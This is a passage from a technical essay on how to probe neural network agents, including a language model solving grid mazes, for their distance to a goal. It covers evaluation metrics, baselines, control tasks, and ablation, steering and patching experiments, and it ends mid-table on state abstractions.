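*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends reading R² alongside MAE and RMSE, because R² does not directly express the size of the errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) plots MAE and R² at every layer for probes that decode numbers from a language model. MAE needs a reference point, such as the MAE of always guessing the median distance, because an error of 3 steps matters much more in a small room than in a whole building.

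Rank correlation shows whether the probe puts distances in the right order, even when their spacing is wrong. If an agent encodes only its value, with γ at 0.9 and distances up to 100, a linear probe's R² is 0.46, but its predictions have a rank correlation of 1 with distance.

Breaking the errors down by true distance would show where they occur. Least-squares predictions tend toward the mean. If the relation is linear and the probe is well calibrated, an R² of 0.42 means that its predictions move, on average, only 42% of the way from the mean to the true distance. With a mean of 8 steps, the probe will predict about 5 on average when the agent is one step from the goal and about 13 when it is twenty steps away. The researcher should report the MAE and the average signed error for each band of distances. A separate R² for each band would be misleading, because the labels within a band hardly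 vary.

The same goes for other conditions that might change the code. *ALER* (2026), a paper on agents with a learned memory, tested whether probes could decode the cue an agent had seen in the previous corridor of a maze. A probe fitted on corridors of length 50 scored 0.98, while one transferred from another length scored 0.52, a difference that a single pooled score could have hidden.

Finally, the score needs a confidence interval. Hawinkel and colleagues observe that researchers usually report only a point estimate for held-out R², and they derive a standard error for it. Their formulas, like Tipton's, assume independent samples, but the steps of an episode are not independent.

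The simplest remedy is a bootstrap over whole episodes. The researcher samples the test episodes with replacement, drawing as many as the original set had, and recomputes R² from all their steps. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the R² values form the confidence interval.

Resampling single steps instead of whole episodes can make the interval far too narrow. With 300 episodes of 20 steps and a correlation of 0.5 between squared errors in the same episode, the 6,000 steps carry about as much information about the average squared error as 570 independent ones. The correct interval for that average is more than three times as wide as the one from resampling steps.

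If several episodes share a maze, as in Arghal and colleagues' data, the researcher should resample mazes. To compare two probes, the researcher should draw the same mazes for both and compute the difference each time, because an unusually hard set of mazes then affects both scores. The resulting intervals cover only the choice of test mazes. Including uncertainty from the training data also requires refitting the probe on resampled training mazes.

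## Baselines and other sources of the score

Belinkov imagines a probing experiment with a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The same question applies to an R² of 0.42 for distance. R² already compares the probe with a predictor that always guesses the mean, but that predictor is easy to beat. A probe can beat it by reading off the size of the grid or by using the hidden states of an untrained network.

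Four baselines cover most of these possibilities:

| Baseline | What the probe receives | What its score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Covariates only | Grid size, wall density or elapsed time, but no hidden state | How well things that merely go with distance predict it |
| Shuffled labels | The hidden state, with the distances reassigned at random | How much score the fitting procedure produces without any real relationship |
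| Raw input | The agent's observations | How much of the score was available before the network did anything |
| Untrained network | Hidden states from the same architecture with random weights | How much the architecture passes on without learning |

### How much grid size explains

Arghal and colleagues used grids of five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15. If the outer ring of each grid is wall, as in their prompt's example, the interiors are 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 cells wide. Suppose these interiors are open, and the agent and the goal are each in a random cell. For an interior n cells wide, the Manhattan distance has

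$$\text{mean} = \frac{2(n^2-1)}{3n}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{(n^2-1)(n^2+2)}{9n^2}$$

| Interior width | Mean distance | Variance of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| 11 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| 13 | 8.6 | 18.9 |

With equal numbers of each size, the five means have a variance of about 3.7, and the variance within a size averages 10.0. The total is 13.7, so grid size alone explains about 27% of the variance in distance. (This and the other worked examples in this section are original calculations.)

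The researchers report that their map probe recognized padding almost perfectly, and they take this to mean that GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states capture grid size with high precision. A linear distance probe could easily use this information if the model encodes size linearly, because the mean distance rises by about 1.35 steps from each grid size to the next.

### Removing the covariate's share

To find out what the hidden state adds, the researcher can compare a probe that receives only the covariates with one that receives both the covariates and the hidden state:

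$$R^2_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{cov}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{cov}}}$$

This has the same form as the within-maze R², but uses the share of variance that the covariates explain instead of the share between mazes. Statisticians call it a partial R². It differs from the "adjusted R²" that statistics software prints, which corrects for the number of predictors.

If the full score is 0.42 and grid size alone scores 0.27, the adjusted score is about 0.21. The other three published scores, 0.47, 0.40 and 0.36, become about 0.28, 0.18 and 0.13. On these assumptions, the hidden state before reasoning explains only about a fifth of the variation in distance among grids of the same size.

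These numbers illustrate the method and do not correct the published result. The calculation assumes that the published scores pool all five sizes and that the linear probe already made full use of grid size. If the probe did not, adding grid size would raise the full score above 0.42, and the adjusted score would be higher than 0.21.

The 27% also assumes that the researchers recorded one random position per grid. If the agent instead walks straight to the goal and the researchers keep every step, all the grids contribute many short distances, so size explains only about 12% and the adjusted score is 0.34. The real grids also have inner walls, which lengthen the routes. The published scores imply a label variance of at least about 20, compared with 13.7 here, so the real distances must have a different distribution. Determining how much of the 0.42 comes from grid size would require a covariate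 baseline on the actual data.

Some studies subtract the baseline's score from the score of a probe that sees only the hidden state. *Conditional probing* (2021) explains why it is better to use a combined probe, which sees both the baseline and the hidden state. Suppose grid size alone and the hidden state alone each give an R² of 0.27. The simple difference is 0 whether the hidden state contains only the grid size or something unrelated to it, but the combined probe's R² stays at 0.27 in the first case and rises to 0.54 in the second. Because both probes in *Conditional probing* receive the baseline, repeating the baseline's information in the hidden state doesn't raise the score.

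The covariate's share is an estimate, and its error carries over into the adjusted score. Braun (2026) ran into this problem in *Excess Separability* when testing whether language models had seen benchmark questions during training. The method measures how much better a probe separates two sets of questions than their surface features would allow. When Braun re-estimated the correction for surface features on different random splits of the data, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the random fluctuations against which the method tests its result. Including this variation raised the p-value of the paper's one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A confidence interval for an adjusted distance score should therefore also reflect the variation from refitting both probes.

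### Wall density and elapsed time

Wall density can have as large an effect as grid size. Suppose half of a set of grids with 11×11 interiors are open, and walls double the length of every route in the other half. Knowing which half a grid belongs to then explains about 28% of the variance in distance. A network could detect this difference from the proportion of wall symbols in the text, without working out any route.

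Size and density also make the task harder, so a hidden state that reflected only difficulty could partly predict distance. Arghal and colleagues find that the agent's share of optimal moves falls roughly linearly with distance up to about 20 steps. But when they control for size and density, distance has a significant effect only on the larger grids. Their distance probes need the same control, such as a baseline that predicts the average training distance for each of the 30 combinations of size and density.

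For agents with a memory, elapsed time is another covariate. An agent that always starts 20 steps from the goal and takes the shortest route is 20 − t steps away after t steps, so a probe that finds a step counter in the agent's memory has an R² of 1. Varying the starting distance weakens the relation but doesn't remove it. If starting distances are spread evenly from 10 to 30 steps and the researcher records every step, the number of steps taken still explains about 47% of the variance in distance. GPT-OSS-20B cannot use elapsed time, because its prompt has no record of earlier steps. A recurrent agent's memory changes at every step and may well encode elapsed time.

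*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run (patching) will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing only a state's position. One control shuffles the success labels among states at the same position, which preserves the effect of position but removes any other link between the states and success.

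All 50 of the paper's main probes did better on the real labels than on these shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For a navigating agent, the equivalent is to shuffle distances among hidden states recorded at the same time step. In the example with starting distances from 10 to 30, a probe trained and tested on such labels could still reach an R-squared of about 0.47, and only a higher value would be evidence that the hidden states encode anything beyond elapsed time.

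### Shuffled labels and control tasks

If the researcher shuffles all the distances at random, the probe has no real relationship to learn, so the held-out R² should be about 0 or below. A clearly positive score points to a mistake in the procedure, such as using the test data to choose the best of many layers.

Shuffling the distance labels row by row can miss a leak between neighbouring steps, because those steps get unrelated labels and a probe can't benefit from having seen the step before or after. It is better to give each episode the whole sequence of distances from another episode. These false labels change as smoothly as the real ones, so a probe with a leaky data split will score well on them too.

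Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a similar idea into a test of the probe itself. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Since the assignments were arbitrary, a probe could get them right only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

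| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it learns random labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the MLP to 10 hidden units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and units during training, is a popular way to limit probes, but it did not reliably help.

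A control task for distance could assign each pair of agent and goal cells a random distance, drawn from the real distances, and reuse it whenever that pair comes up. The same pairs have to appear in both the training and test data, because no probe can predict a random label for a new pair. The control has to suit the property being probed, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to design one for properties that don't belong to single words.

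A control task like this does not detect covariates. In the open-grid example, a distance probe that used only grid size would score 0.27 on the real labels and about 0 on the random ones. Its selectivity would be 0.27, even though it used no information about the agent's position. Drawing each random distance from grids of the same size would fix this, as long as each size had its own set of pairs.

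Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to using selectivity to choose a probe. Pure memorization is the ideal way to solve a control task, so choosing for selectivity favours probes that memorize poorly. They see no reason to penalize memorization and recommend the most accurate probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden state contains.

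On one-hot codes, a bilinear probe that stores a maze's distances in a table could store random distances just as easily, so its selectivity would be 0 despite a perfect score. A researcher who rejected it for that reason and used a linear probe instead would get an R² of at most about 0.20 on an open grid. Selectivity helps researchers judge how much of a high score is due to the probe, but using it to choose a probe makes a low score more likely.

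As another control, Arghal and colleagues varied the size of their plan decoder, the probe for the agent's next ten moves. They reasoned that if the decoder were solving the maze itself, a larger one should do better. A four-layer decoder did not consistently beat smaller ones. This is some evidence that the decoder was not solving the maze, but with 3,000 training runs the largest one may have overfitted.

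### The information was already in the input

A network computes its hidden state from its input, so anyone who has the input and the network can compute the hidden state too. The hidden state h therefore cannot contain more information about the distance d than the input x does:

$$I(d;h) \le I(d;x)$$

This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which holds that processing data can lose information but can't add any. Pimentel and colleagues apply it to BERT, a language model whose hidden states researchers had often probed for grammar. They add that two different sentences will almost never produce the same hidden states. In principle, the sentence could therefore be recovered from the hidden states, so both contain the same amount of information about its grammar.

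A text grid completely determines the shortest-path distance, so in principle a perfect probe would have an R² of 1 on GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states. That score would show only that the grid determines the distance. This argument ignores the limited precision of the numbers in a real network and assumes a probe that no one could train. Still, it shows that a low R² on a fully visible grid mainly reflects how easily a particular probe can extract the distance. Pimentel and colleagues say that probing research should concentrate on this ease of extraction, which still lacks a rigorous definition.

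For an agent with a memory, x includes everything it has observed since the episode began. A fair raw-input baseline has to receive the whole history, because the current observation may contain no information about a wall that the agent touched fifty steps ago.

Comparing the probe's score with a baseline on the raw input shows whether the network has made the distance easier to extract. If the input consists of the agent's and goal's coordinates on an open grid, a linear probe on the input can have an R² of 0, so a score of 0.42 on the hidden state would be an improvement. The baseline would be higher with the full text of Arghal and colleagues' grids. Suppose a linear probe receives one input for each combination of cell and symbol, with smaller grids padded to 15×15. The padding reveals the grid's size, so this probe could score at least 0.27 in the open-grid example without using the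 position of anything inside the grid.

A stronger model trained on the raw input can serve as an upper reference, which Belinkov calls a skyline. A search algorithm would get an R² of 1 here, but a probe has to learn from examples, so a fairer reference is an MLP trained on the raw grids, with the same mazes and the same number of samples. If the MLP scored only 0.45, the hidden state's 0.42 would be close to what this amount of data allows, and calling it low would be misleading.

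A probe can also score higher on the raw input than on the hidden state. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. When they probed for parts of speech, BERT gave more information than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In several of the others, the estimated gain from BERT was negative. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's hidden states also identify the word. The researchers attribute the negative estimates to probes that had too little data to extract everything. So a network may still encode distance even if a probe predicts it better from the raw grid than from the hidden state.

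*World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies this kind of baseline to claims that language models represent the world. It repeats published analyses with fixed word vectors in place of the models' hidden states, to measure how much of the evidence was already present in relations between words. It cites a 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues in which three language models predicted the coordinates of cities no better than such vectors. Critics point out that the 2021 study covered only a few hundred cities and small models.

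### Untrained networks and a distance sensor

An untrained network with random weights still passes on much of its input. One kind of agent that Dwivedi and colleagues studied in 2022 had to reach a given point in a room, and its input included the distance to that point. They trained two such agents with different image encoders and compared them with two untrained counterparts. All four networks received observations from the same human-steered routes, so differences in behaviour could not affect the comparison. The probes were sets of decision trees, scored by the correlation between predicted and true values in new episodes.

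The probes could predict the distance to the target from all four networks, trained or not. When the researchers replaced the sensor's output with random noise, the probes could no longer predict the distance from any network. The high scores therefore came from the sensor's output and were not evidence that training had taught the agents to estimate distance. The researchers expected this result, but someone who probed only the trained agents could easily have concluded that training had produced the high scores.

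The same comparison was more informative for the agent's distance from its starting point. With the sensor on, probes could predict this distance from the trained networks but not from the untrained ones. The sensor doesn't supply that distance, so training must have made a difference. It is less clear what the trained agents encoded, because the most important unit for one probe was almost constant. The researchers suspect that the probe combined it with units that track the target.

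If a language model reads the grid, a probe on an untrained copy of the model would probably also predict distance better than the mean does. Even with random weights, attention would mix information from all the earlier tokens, so the result would reflect the numbers of walls and open cells. That could be enough for the probe to estimate the grid's size and wall density, which partly predict the distance.

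A trained network that only matches an untrained one may still encode the property. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe for parts of speech was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network. But its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network, so the probe on ELMo could rely less on memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang also describe an experiment by Zhang and Bowman (2018) in which an untrained network almost matched trained ones, but the trained networks did significantly better when the probes had less training data. A distance study could compare scores at several training set sizes with little extra work.

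### When every representation scores the same

A probe can also score so high on every representation that its scores no longer distinguish good ones from bad ones. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, an MLP probe scored almost 1 on raw, randomly scrambled and learned goal representations. With a bilinear probe, a random projection to 256 numbers scored higher than the raw coordinates. Any code that identifies the goal is enough for a high score, so these scores can't show whether the code itself is related to distance.

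The paper's alternative, min-plus decoding, has no weights to train. It applies to representations that describe a goal by its distances from a set of landmarks, which are known locations $a_1, \dots, a_K$ in the maze. If $\varphi_i(g)$ is the stored distance from landmark i to the goal g, the decoded distance from the agent's state s is

$$\hat{d}(s,g) = \min_i \big[\, d(a_i, s) + \varphi_i(g) \,\big]$$

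Each sum is the length of a route between the agent and the goal through one landmark. No route is shorter than the shortest path, so if the distances are exact, no sum is less than the true distance. The smallest sum equals the true distance if some landmark lies on a shortest path.

Take a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10, the agent in cell 2 and the goal in cell 9:

| Landmark | Distance to agent | Stored distance to goal | Sum |
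|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Cell 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cell 10 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The minimum, 7, is the true distance. If the representation stored 8 instead of 4 for the middle landmark, the decoded distance would be 9. A trained probe could learn to correct a consistent error like this, but min-plus decoding exposes it.

The paper scores a representation by the rank correlation between decoded and true distances. As a check, the researchers made every cell a landmark, and the formula then reproduced the true distances to within rounding error. A table of random numbers that identified each goal equally well had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the true distances. The researchers use this score to measure how much they have corrupted a representation before testing whether the agent navigates worse.

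Min-plus decoding works because the researchers know what each number in the representation is supposed to mean. They can't apply it directly to a language model's 2,880 numbers because nobody knows which of those numbers, if any, represent distances from landmarks. A low score would show only that the representation does not store distances in this form. The random table scored almost 0 even though it identified the goal, from which anyone with a map of the maze could have worked out the distance.

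## Testing whether the agent uses the distance

To test whether the distance affects what an agent does, a researcher can edit the hidden state while the agent is running. There are three common ways to do this:

| Intervention | What a positive result shows | What a null result can mean | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal (ablation): hold some units, or one direction, at a fixed value | The agent relied on something they carried | The agent didn't need it, or had a copy elsewhere | Remove as many random units, or a random direction |
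| Addition (steering): push the hidden state along the probe's direction | The agent's behaviour is sensitive to that direction | The agent ignores it, or the push was too small or in the wrong place | Push equally far in a random direction |
| Patching: copy in hidden states from a run on a changed grid | The copied states carry a difference between the grids that affects behaviour | The action depends on other layers or positions | Copy from a grid where the best move is the same |

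A null result, like a low R², is ambiguous. The agent may not use the distance, or the researcher may have edited the wrong part of the hidden state.

### Removing units

Dwivedi and colleagues tested an agent that has a sensor for the target's distance and direction and normally reached the target in about 88% of episodes. They ranked its 512 units by how much each contributed to the probes' predictions, and used the ranking to choose which units to remove. They removed a unit by fixing it at its mean over the training episodes, so that it no longer carried information about the current step.

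Removing 50 random units had almost no effect. Removing the 50 units most relevant to the agent's distance from its starting point brought its success rate close to zero, and episodes ran to the limit of 500 steps. Six of those units were also among the 50 most relevant to the distance to the target. Removing only these six caused a drastic drop in performance, which the researchers attribute to the loss of target distance.

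Fixing 50 random units made almost no difference, so the effect of fixing these six is unlikely to be an accident. But fixing a unit removes all the information it carries, and the six may have encoded the target's direction as well as its distance. The experiment therefore shows that the agent uses these units, but is weaker evidence that it uses the distance in particular. Training new probes after the removal would show which of the two quantities was lost.

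Probes could also use the same agent's hidden state to predict which nearby spots the agent could reach, but removing the 50 units most relevant to those predictions had almost no effect. The agent may not use this information, or other units may hold copies of it. Dwivedi and colleagues take the small effect of removing a tenth of the units as a sign of redundancy.

The choice of performance measure can matter too. In a second agent, trained to find objects, removing units associated with reachability made its paths less efficient but raised its success rate, possibly because it explored more. A researcher who measured only success would have missed the loss of efficiency.

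The value at which a unit is fixed can also affect the result. If a unit normally varies between 5 and 7, fixing it at its mean of 6 is a small change, but setting it to 0 pushes the network into a state it never otherwise enters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each removal as a dose and compares the doses from inserting zero and inserting the mean. A large effect from a large dose may only show that the edit broke the network.

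Other components can also compensate for a removal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes backup components in language models that become active when another component fails. In one study, they made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a component that normally adds 10 points to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 3. An effect of that size is usually still visible, but a backup that compensated fully would hide the component's role. One way to find backups, cited in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, is to remove the main component and then see which other removals have become more harmful.

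### Removing a direction

A linear probe usually spreads its weights over many units, so a researcher may prefer to remove the direction in which the weight vector $w$ points. With the hidden state measured from its average, the edit is

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

After this edit, the probe predicts the same distance for every hidden state. However, the hidden states may still encode the distance, because the best direction for reading a quantity can differ from the direction in which the network stores it.

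Suppose unit 1 contains the distance plus an unrelated signal, and unit 2 contains only the unrelated signal. The best linear probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 and has an R² of 1. Removing the probe's direction from the activations leaves each unit with the unrelated signal plus half the distance. If the distance and the signal have equal variance, a newly trained probe would still have an R² of 0.2. An agent that acts on unit 1 would still receive half the distance, so its continued success wouldn't show that it can succeed without the distance.

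The researcher should therefore train a new probe after the removal. Iterative null-space projection, an established method, removes the new probe's direction too, then repeats the training and removal until no linear probe succeeds. Each round also removes other information, so the control must remove the same number of random directions.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tested whether a recurrent network that solves 30×30 mazes uses the directions found by linear probes. The network takes the whole maze as input and marks a path from start to goal, refining its answer over 16 steps. By the last step, the probes could predict with about 90% accuracy properties such as whether the path was valid. But removing the probes' directions affected the network's answers no more than removing random directions did.

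A broader edit to the same network had a large effect. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the low-level state with one from a different maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points at every step from step 4 onward. Replacing the high-level state did little until the last step, where it lowered the share by 26 points. Probes could decode information about the path from both states, so probe accuracy could not have revealed this difference.

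The probe directions were unimportant, but these results make it hard to argue from that alone that the network ignores path information. The information that affects its answers seems to be spread more widely than those directions. But the drop in valid paths shows only that the state from the other maze disrupted the solution. To show that this state contains a route, the researcher would also need to check whether the network starts to draw the other maze's path.

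*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) looks for the part of a probe's direction that the model uses. It splits a language model's hidden states into features and ranks them twice, once by how strongly the probe weights them and once by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the output far more often than removing the same number of random features, or of features that ranked highly only on the probe's list. The study concludes that many of the features a probe uses help it predict but don't drive the model's behaviour.

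### Adding a direction

Steering changes the distance instead of removing it. To raise a linear probe's prediction by δ steps, the researcher adds the smallest vector that has this effect:

$$h' = h + \frac{\delta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

*Representation Without Control* (2026) describes combining readout and steering as a stronger test than using either alone. In a successful example, Nanda and colleagues edited the board represented in the Othello network, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

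The effect of steering the distance is harder to predict. An agent at a junction 10 steps from its goal would normally make the same move if the goal were 12 steps away, because the right direction doesn't depend on the number of steps. If its moves stay the same after steering, it may still use the distance for something else. A better test is to check a decision that does depend on the distance, such as when to stop. If the agent uses the stored distance to decide whether it has arrived, lowering it to 0 should make the agent stop early.

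With γ at 0.9, raising the distance from 5 to 7 steps should also lower an accurate value estimate from 0.59 to 0.48. But in agents with separate outputs for policy and value, the value output doesn't choose the action, so a drop in the estimate would show only that the distance affects the value output, not that the agent uses the distance to navigate.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses tasks in which the correct response to an edit is known. The agent and a random process take turns, in random order, adding symbols to a sequence. The symbols move a hidden machine from state to state, and the agent gets a reward if the machine ends in an accepting state. In one task the sequence has to end in 101, so the agent benefits from tracking how much of this pattern is already in place.

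Allchin edited the agent's hidden state along the direction that a probe associated with a different machine state, then checked whether the agent's preferred symbol changed to the one that the machine's rules predicted. The control was an edit of the same length in a random direction.

| Agents | Edit along the decoded direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Seven agents with an additional training objective that helped them learn the state | 32–68% | 0–21% |
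| Five agents trained on reward alone, on the 101 task | 4–47% | 4–7% |

The agents in the first row clearly used the decoded state. In the second row, three agents responded more to the decoded direction than to the random one, and two did not. These five agents differed only in the random seed. The machine's state was highly decodable on this task, but decodability did not predict which agents would respond to the edit. Allchin does not conclude that the other two never use the state, since they may use it in a form that this edit did not change.

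An edit can also change the answer without changing the information that the model works from. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*) fine-tuned language models to read a list of moves and write the resulting state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the model's hidden state but left the written text unchanged. Under two sets of rules, the next state followed the edited bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits confined to the same number of directions.

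They then kept the edit and changed the upcoming move. The model's answer changed as the rules required, so the edit had given the model a new state to work from rather than just pushing it toward a particular answer.

A similar test would suit an agent that keeps the distance in its memory. Suppose the researcher changes the stored distance from 8 to 12 and lets the agent take one step toward the goal. A probe should then read 11 if the agent updates the stored number, or 7 if it calculates the distance afresh from each observation. The researcher would still need to test whether the number affects the agent's moves.

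The size of the edit also matters. Shih and colleagues also tested ordinary steering vectors on two simpler tasks, changing verbs to the past tense and translating English words into Spanish. The vectors that worked were respectively 77 and 26 times as large as the typical change in the hidden state when the model did the task naturally. At natural size, they had almost no effect. If steering by two steps of distance requires an edit far larger than the difference between the hidden states at two real positions two steps apart, success is weak evidence of how the agent normally navigates.

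A random direction may also be too weak a control. One of the two models in that comparison responded mainly to the vector for its task, but the other responded to several structured directions of the same size. A distance study could also steer along the directions for grid size or elapsed time to check that the response is specific to distance.

### A failed attempt to redirect an agent

*Searching for Goals* found that adding the directions of linear probes to an agent's hidden state did not make it pursue other goals. The agent is a small transformer, with about 5 million parameters, that plays a survival game called Craftax. The probes could predict which of several candidate goals, such as gathering a particular resource, fitted the agent's situation, but probes on the raw observation were just as accurate.

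The study offers limited evidence for its conclusion that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. As with distance, the agent could use a representation of its goal even though probes do equally well on the raw input. The failed steering is evidence that the agent doesn't use the particular directions the probes found, but it could store its goal in a nonlinear form or spread it over several layers.

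A second experiment changed the agent's weights instead. The study trained copies of the agent further on different rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copies on the new rewards. The agent was therefore capable of the behaviour that steering had failed to produce.

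The study interprets this as evidence that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, not a general planner that could be given any goal. It reports inconclusive evidence on whether the agent has goal-relevant information that could be used to control it. The transplanted weights came from additional training, so they may have added new behaviour as well as strengthened old habits.

Steering has worked on another small agent. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* examines a maze agent with several possible targets. The activation patterns for different targets were almost identical except in magnitude, and adding the same constant to the activations completely redirected the agent. The researchers found this edit by comparing the activations for different targets, which may explain why it worked when a probe's direction might not have.

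### Patching in the language-model agent

To patch an agent, the researcher runs it on two versions of a grid, saves the hidden states from one run, and copies some of them into the other run. The copied states come from a real run, so they don't have the unnatural values that large steering vectors can produce.

Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B on pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs that shared no optimal move and on which the agent chose an optimal move both times, so a patch that transferred the relevant information should have changed the agent's move. They copied hidden states at four sites: the whole grid, only the changed cells, and the probed positions before and after the written reasoning.

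| Patch | Result |
|---|---|
| One layer (7, 15 or 23) | The move changed in 0 of 456 runs |
| All layers at once | The move always changed |
| Control pairs, where the best move should stay the same | The move stayed the same in 144 of 144 runs |

The controls show that copying hidden states does not by itself disturb the agent. The researchers conclude that no single layer they tested holds the information that determines the action, and that this information is probably distributed across layers. They describe the experiments as preliminary. If every pair of grids went through all three layers, four sites and both directions, the 456 runs would come from only 19 pairs.

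The all-layer patches serve as a positive control because they show that the procedure can change an action, but they don't locate the information. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens has almost the same effect as putting the other grid in the prompt. At the token just before the answer, the patch includes the last layer's hidden state, from which the model computes its move.

According to the paper's main text, those two sites were also the only ones where patching all layers worked. If so, replacing the hidden states at the end of the prompt at every layer didn't change the move, even though the probes had decoded a map and the distance from them. On this evidence, the agent doesn't need the information at those positions to choose its action. It can read the grid again while it reasons. This conclusion depends on the main text being correct, because the appendix says that all-layer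 patching always worked.

The single-layer results at the grid's tokens need a different explanation, because the agent certainly needs the grid. Each layer of a transformer can attend to earlier tokens. If the researcher replaces the grid's hidden states at layer 15, later tokens have already received information from the original grid at earlier layers and can pass it on. If the researcher instead patches a later token, the layers above the patch can attend to the original grid again. The agent can also get information about the original grid from its written reasoning, if that still describes it.

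Shih and colleagues found the same pattern in their verb and translation tasks. They gave the models prompts with shuffled examples and replaced the last token's hidden state with one from a prompt whose examples were correct. Replacing it at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at that layer and all later ones. The later layers could still attend to the shuffled examples, which may have undone the patch.

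Single-layer patching can therefore miss information that a model depends on, much as a linear probe can miss information in a nonlinear form. It is more informative to start with one layer and gradually add neighbouring layers to the patch until the action changes. The researcher should also record the scores behind the model's probabilities. GPT-OSS-20B gives its chosen move a probability close to 1 after reasoning, so a patch could shift the scores considerably without changing the move.

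A successful patch on these grids still wouldn't have shown that the agent uses distance, because moving the goal also changes its location, its direction and the best move. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that a positive result identifies hidden states that handle whatever differs between the two prompts. Isolating distance would require pairs that differ in little else, such as two mazes with the same best first move, one of which has a shortcut near the goal. The researcher could then check whether the number of steps the agent writes in its reasoning changes to match the patched-in distance.

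### Changing the distances before training

Another approach is to train the agent from scratch and control what distance information it receives. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* does this in several simulated mazes, including antmaze-large, a large maze that a four-legged robot has to cross. The agent received each goal as a list of 256 shortest-path distances from landmarks. For comparison, other agents received either a learned approximation of this list or 256 random numbers that identified the goal's cell but were unrelated to distance.

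| Code for the goal | Success on antmaze-large |
|---|---|
| Exact distances | 30.0% |
| Learned approximation | 32.2% |
| Random numbers | 31.9% |

Exact distances were no better than random numbers. The researchers also corrupted the exact distances to varying degrees. The strongest corruption for distant goals made the code rank them roughly in reverse, but success fell by only 6.4 points with one learning method and 5.1 with another. Neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the intervals were wide, so the researchers do not claim that performance was exactly unchanged.

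The comparison might have shown no difference because no change to the input could have improved the agent. To check this, the researchers added the same kind of random code to the agent's own position, and success rose to about 71%. Exact distances raised it to only about 65%. The agent benefited from being able to tell nearby positions apart, which it could do without the code containing any distances.

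These results show that the agents made little use of the distances in the goal code, but the agents may still have used distance information from elsewhere. The random code still identified the goal, and one of the learning methods trains a value function that estimates how soon the agent can reach it. Because the researchers trained a new agent for every code, each agent could have learned the distances it needed from its training data and stored them in its weights.

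Exact distances were useful only when the agent's architecture could use them. The standard agents joined the goal code to the observation and passed both through an ordinary network. Replacing this with cross-attention, which lets the agent's current state determine which landmark distances to use, raised success from 30.0% to 63.2% with exact distances, but only from 32.2% to 36.1% with the learned approximation.

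## From a weak probe to the claim of no internal model

An agent can have a complete map of a maze and never compute how far away the goal is. To choose a move, it only needs to know which neighbouring cell is best, and it can find that out without counting steps. In a maze without loops, for instance, it can block off every dead end on its map, then every new dead end this creates, until the only open cells are those on the route between itself and the goal. It then takes the first step of that route.

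This agent plans with an internal model, so it is a counterexample to the premise that an agent with such a model would encode its distance to the goal. A suitable probe could still recover the distance by counting cells if the agent keeps the whole route in its hidden state, but even the best probe would recover little if the agent keeps only the next move.

### What an agent has to keep

State abstraction theory gives a precise account of what an agent can afford to forget. An abstraction sorts states into groups and treats all the states in a group as the same. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarize five abstractions that the same researchers defined in 2006. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal description of an environment with states, actions and rewards.) The main difference for a distance probe is whether the abstraction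 preserves the environment's dynamics, the value of each action, or only the best action:

| What the abstraction preserves | When it may group states $s_1$ and $s_2$ | What happens to the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Each action has the same reward in both and the same chance of leading to each group | An agent can work it out by planning |
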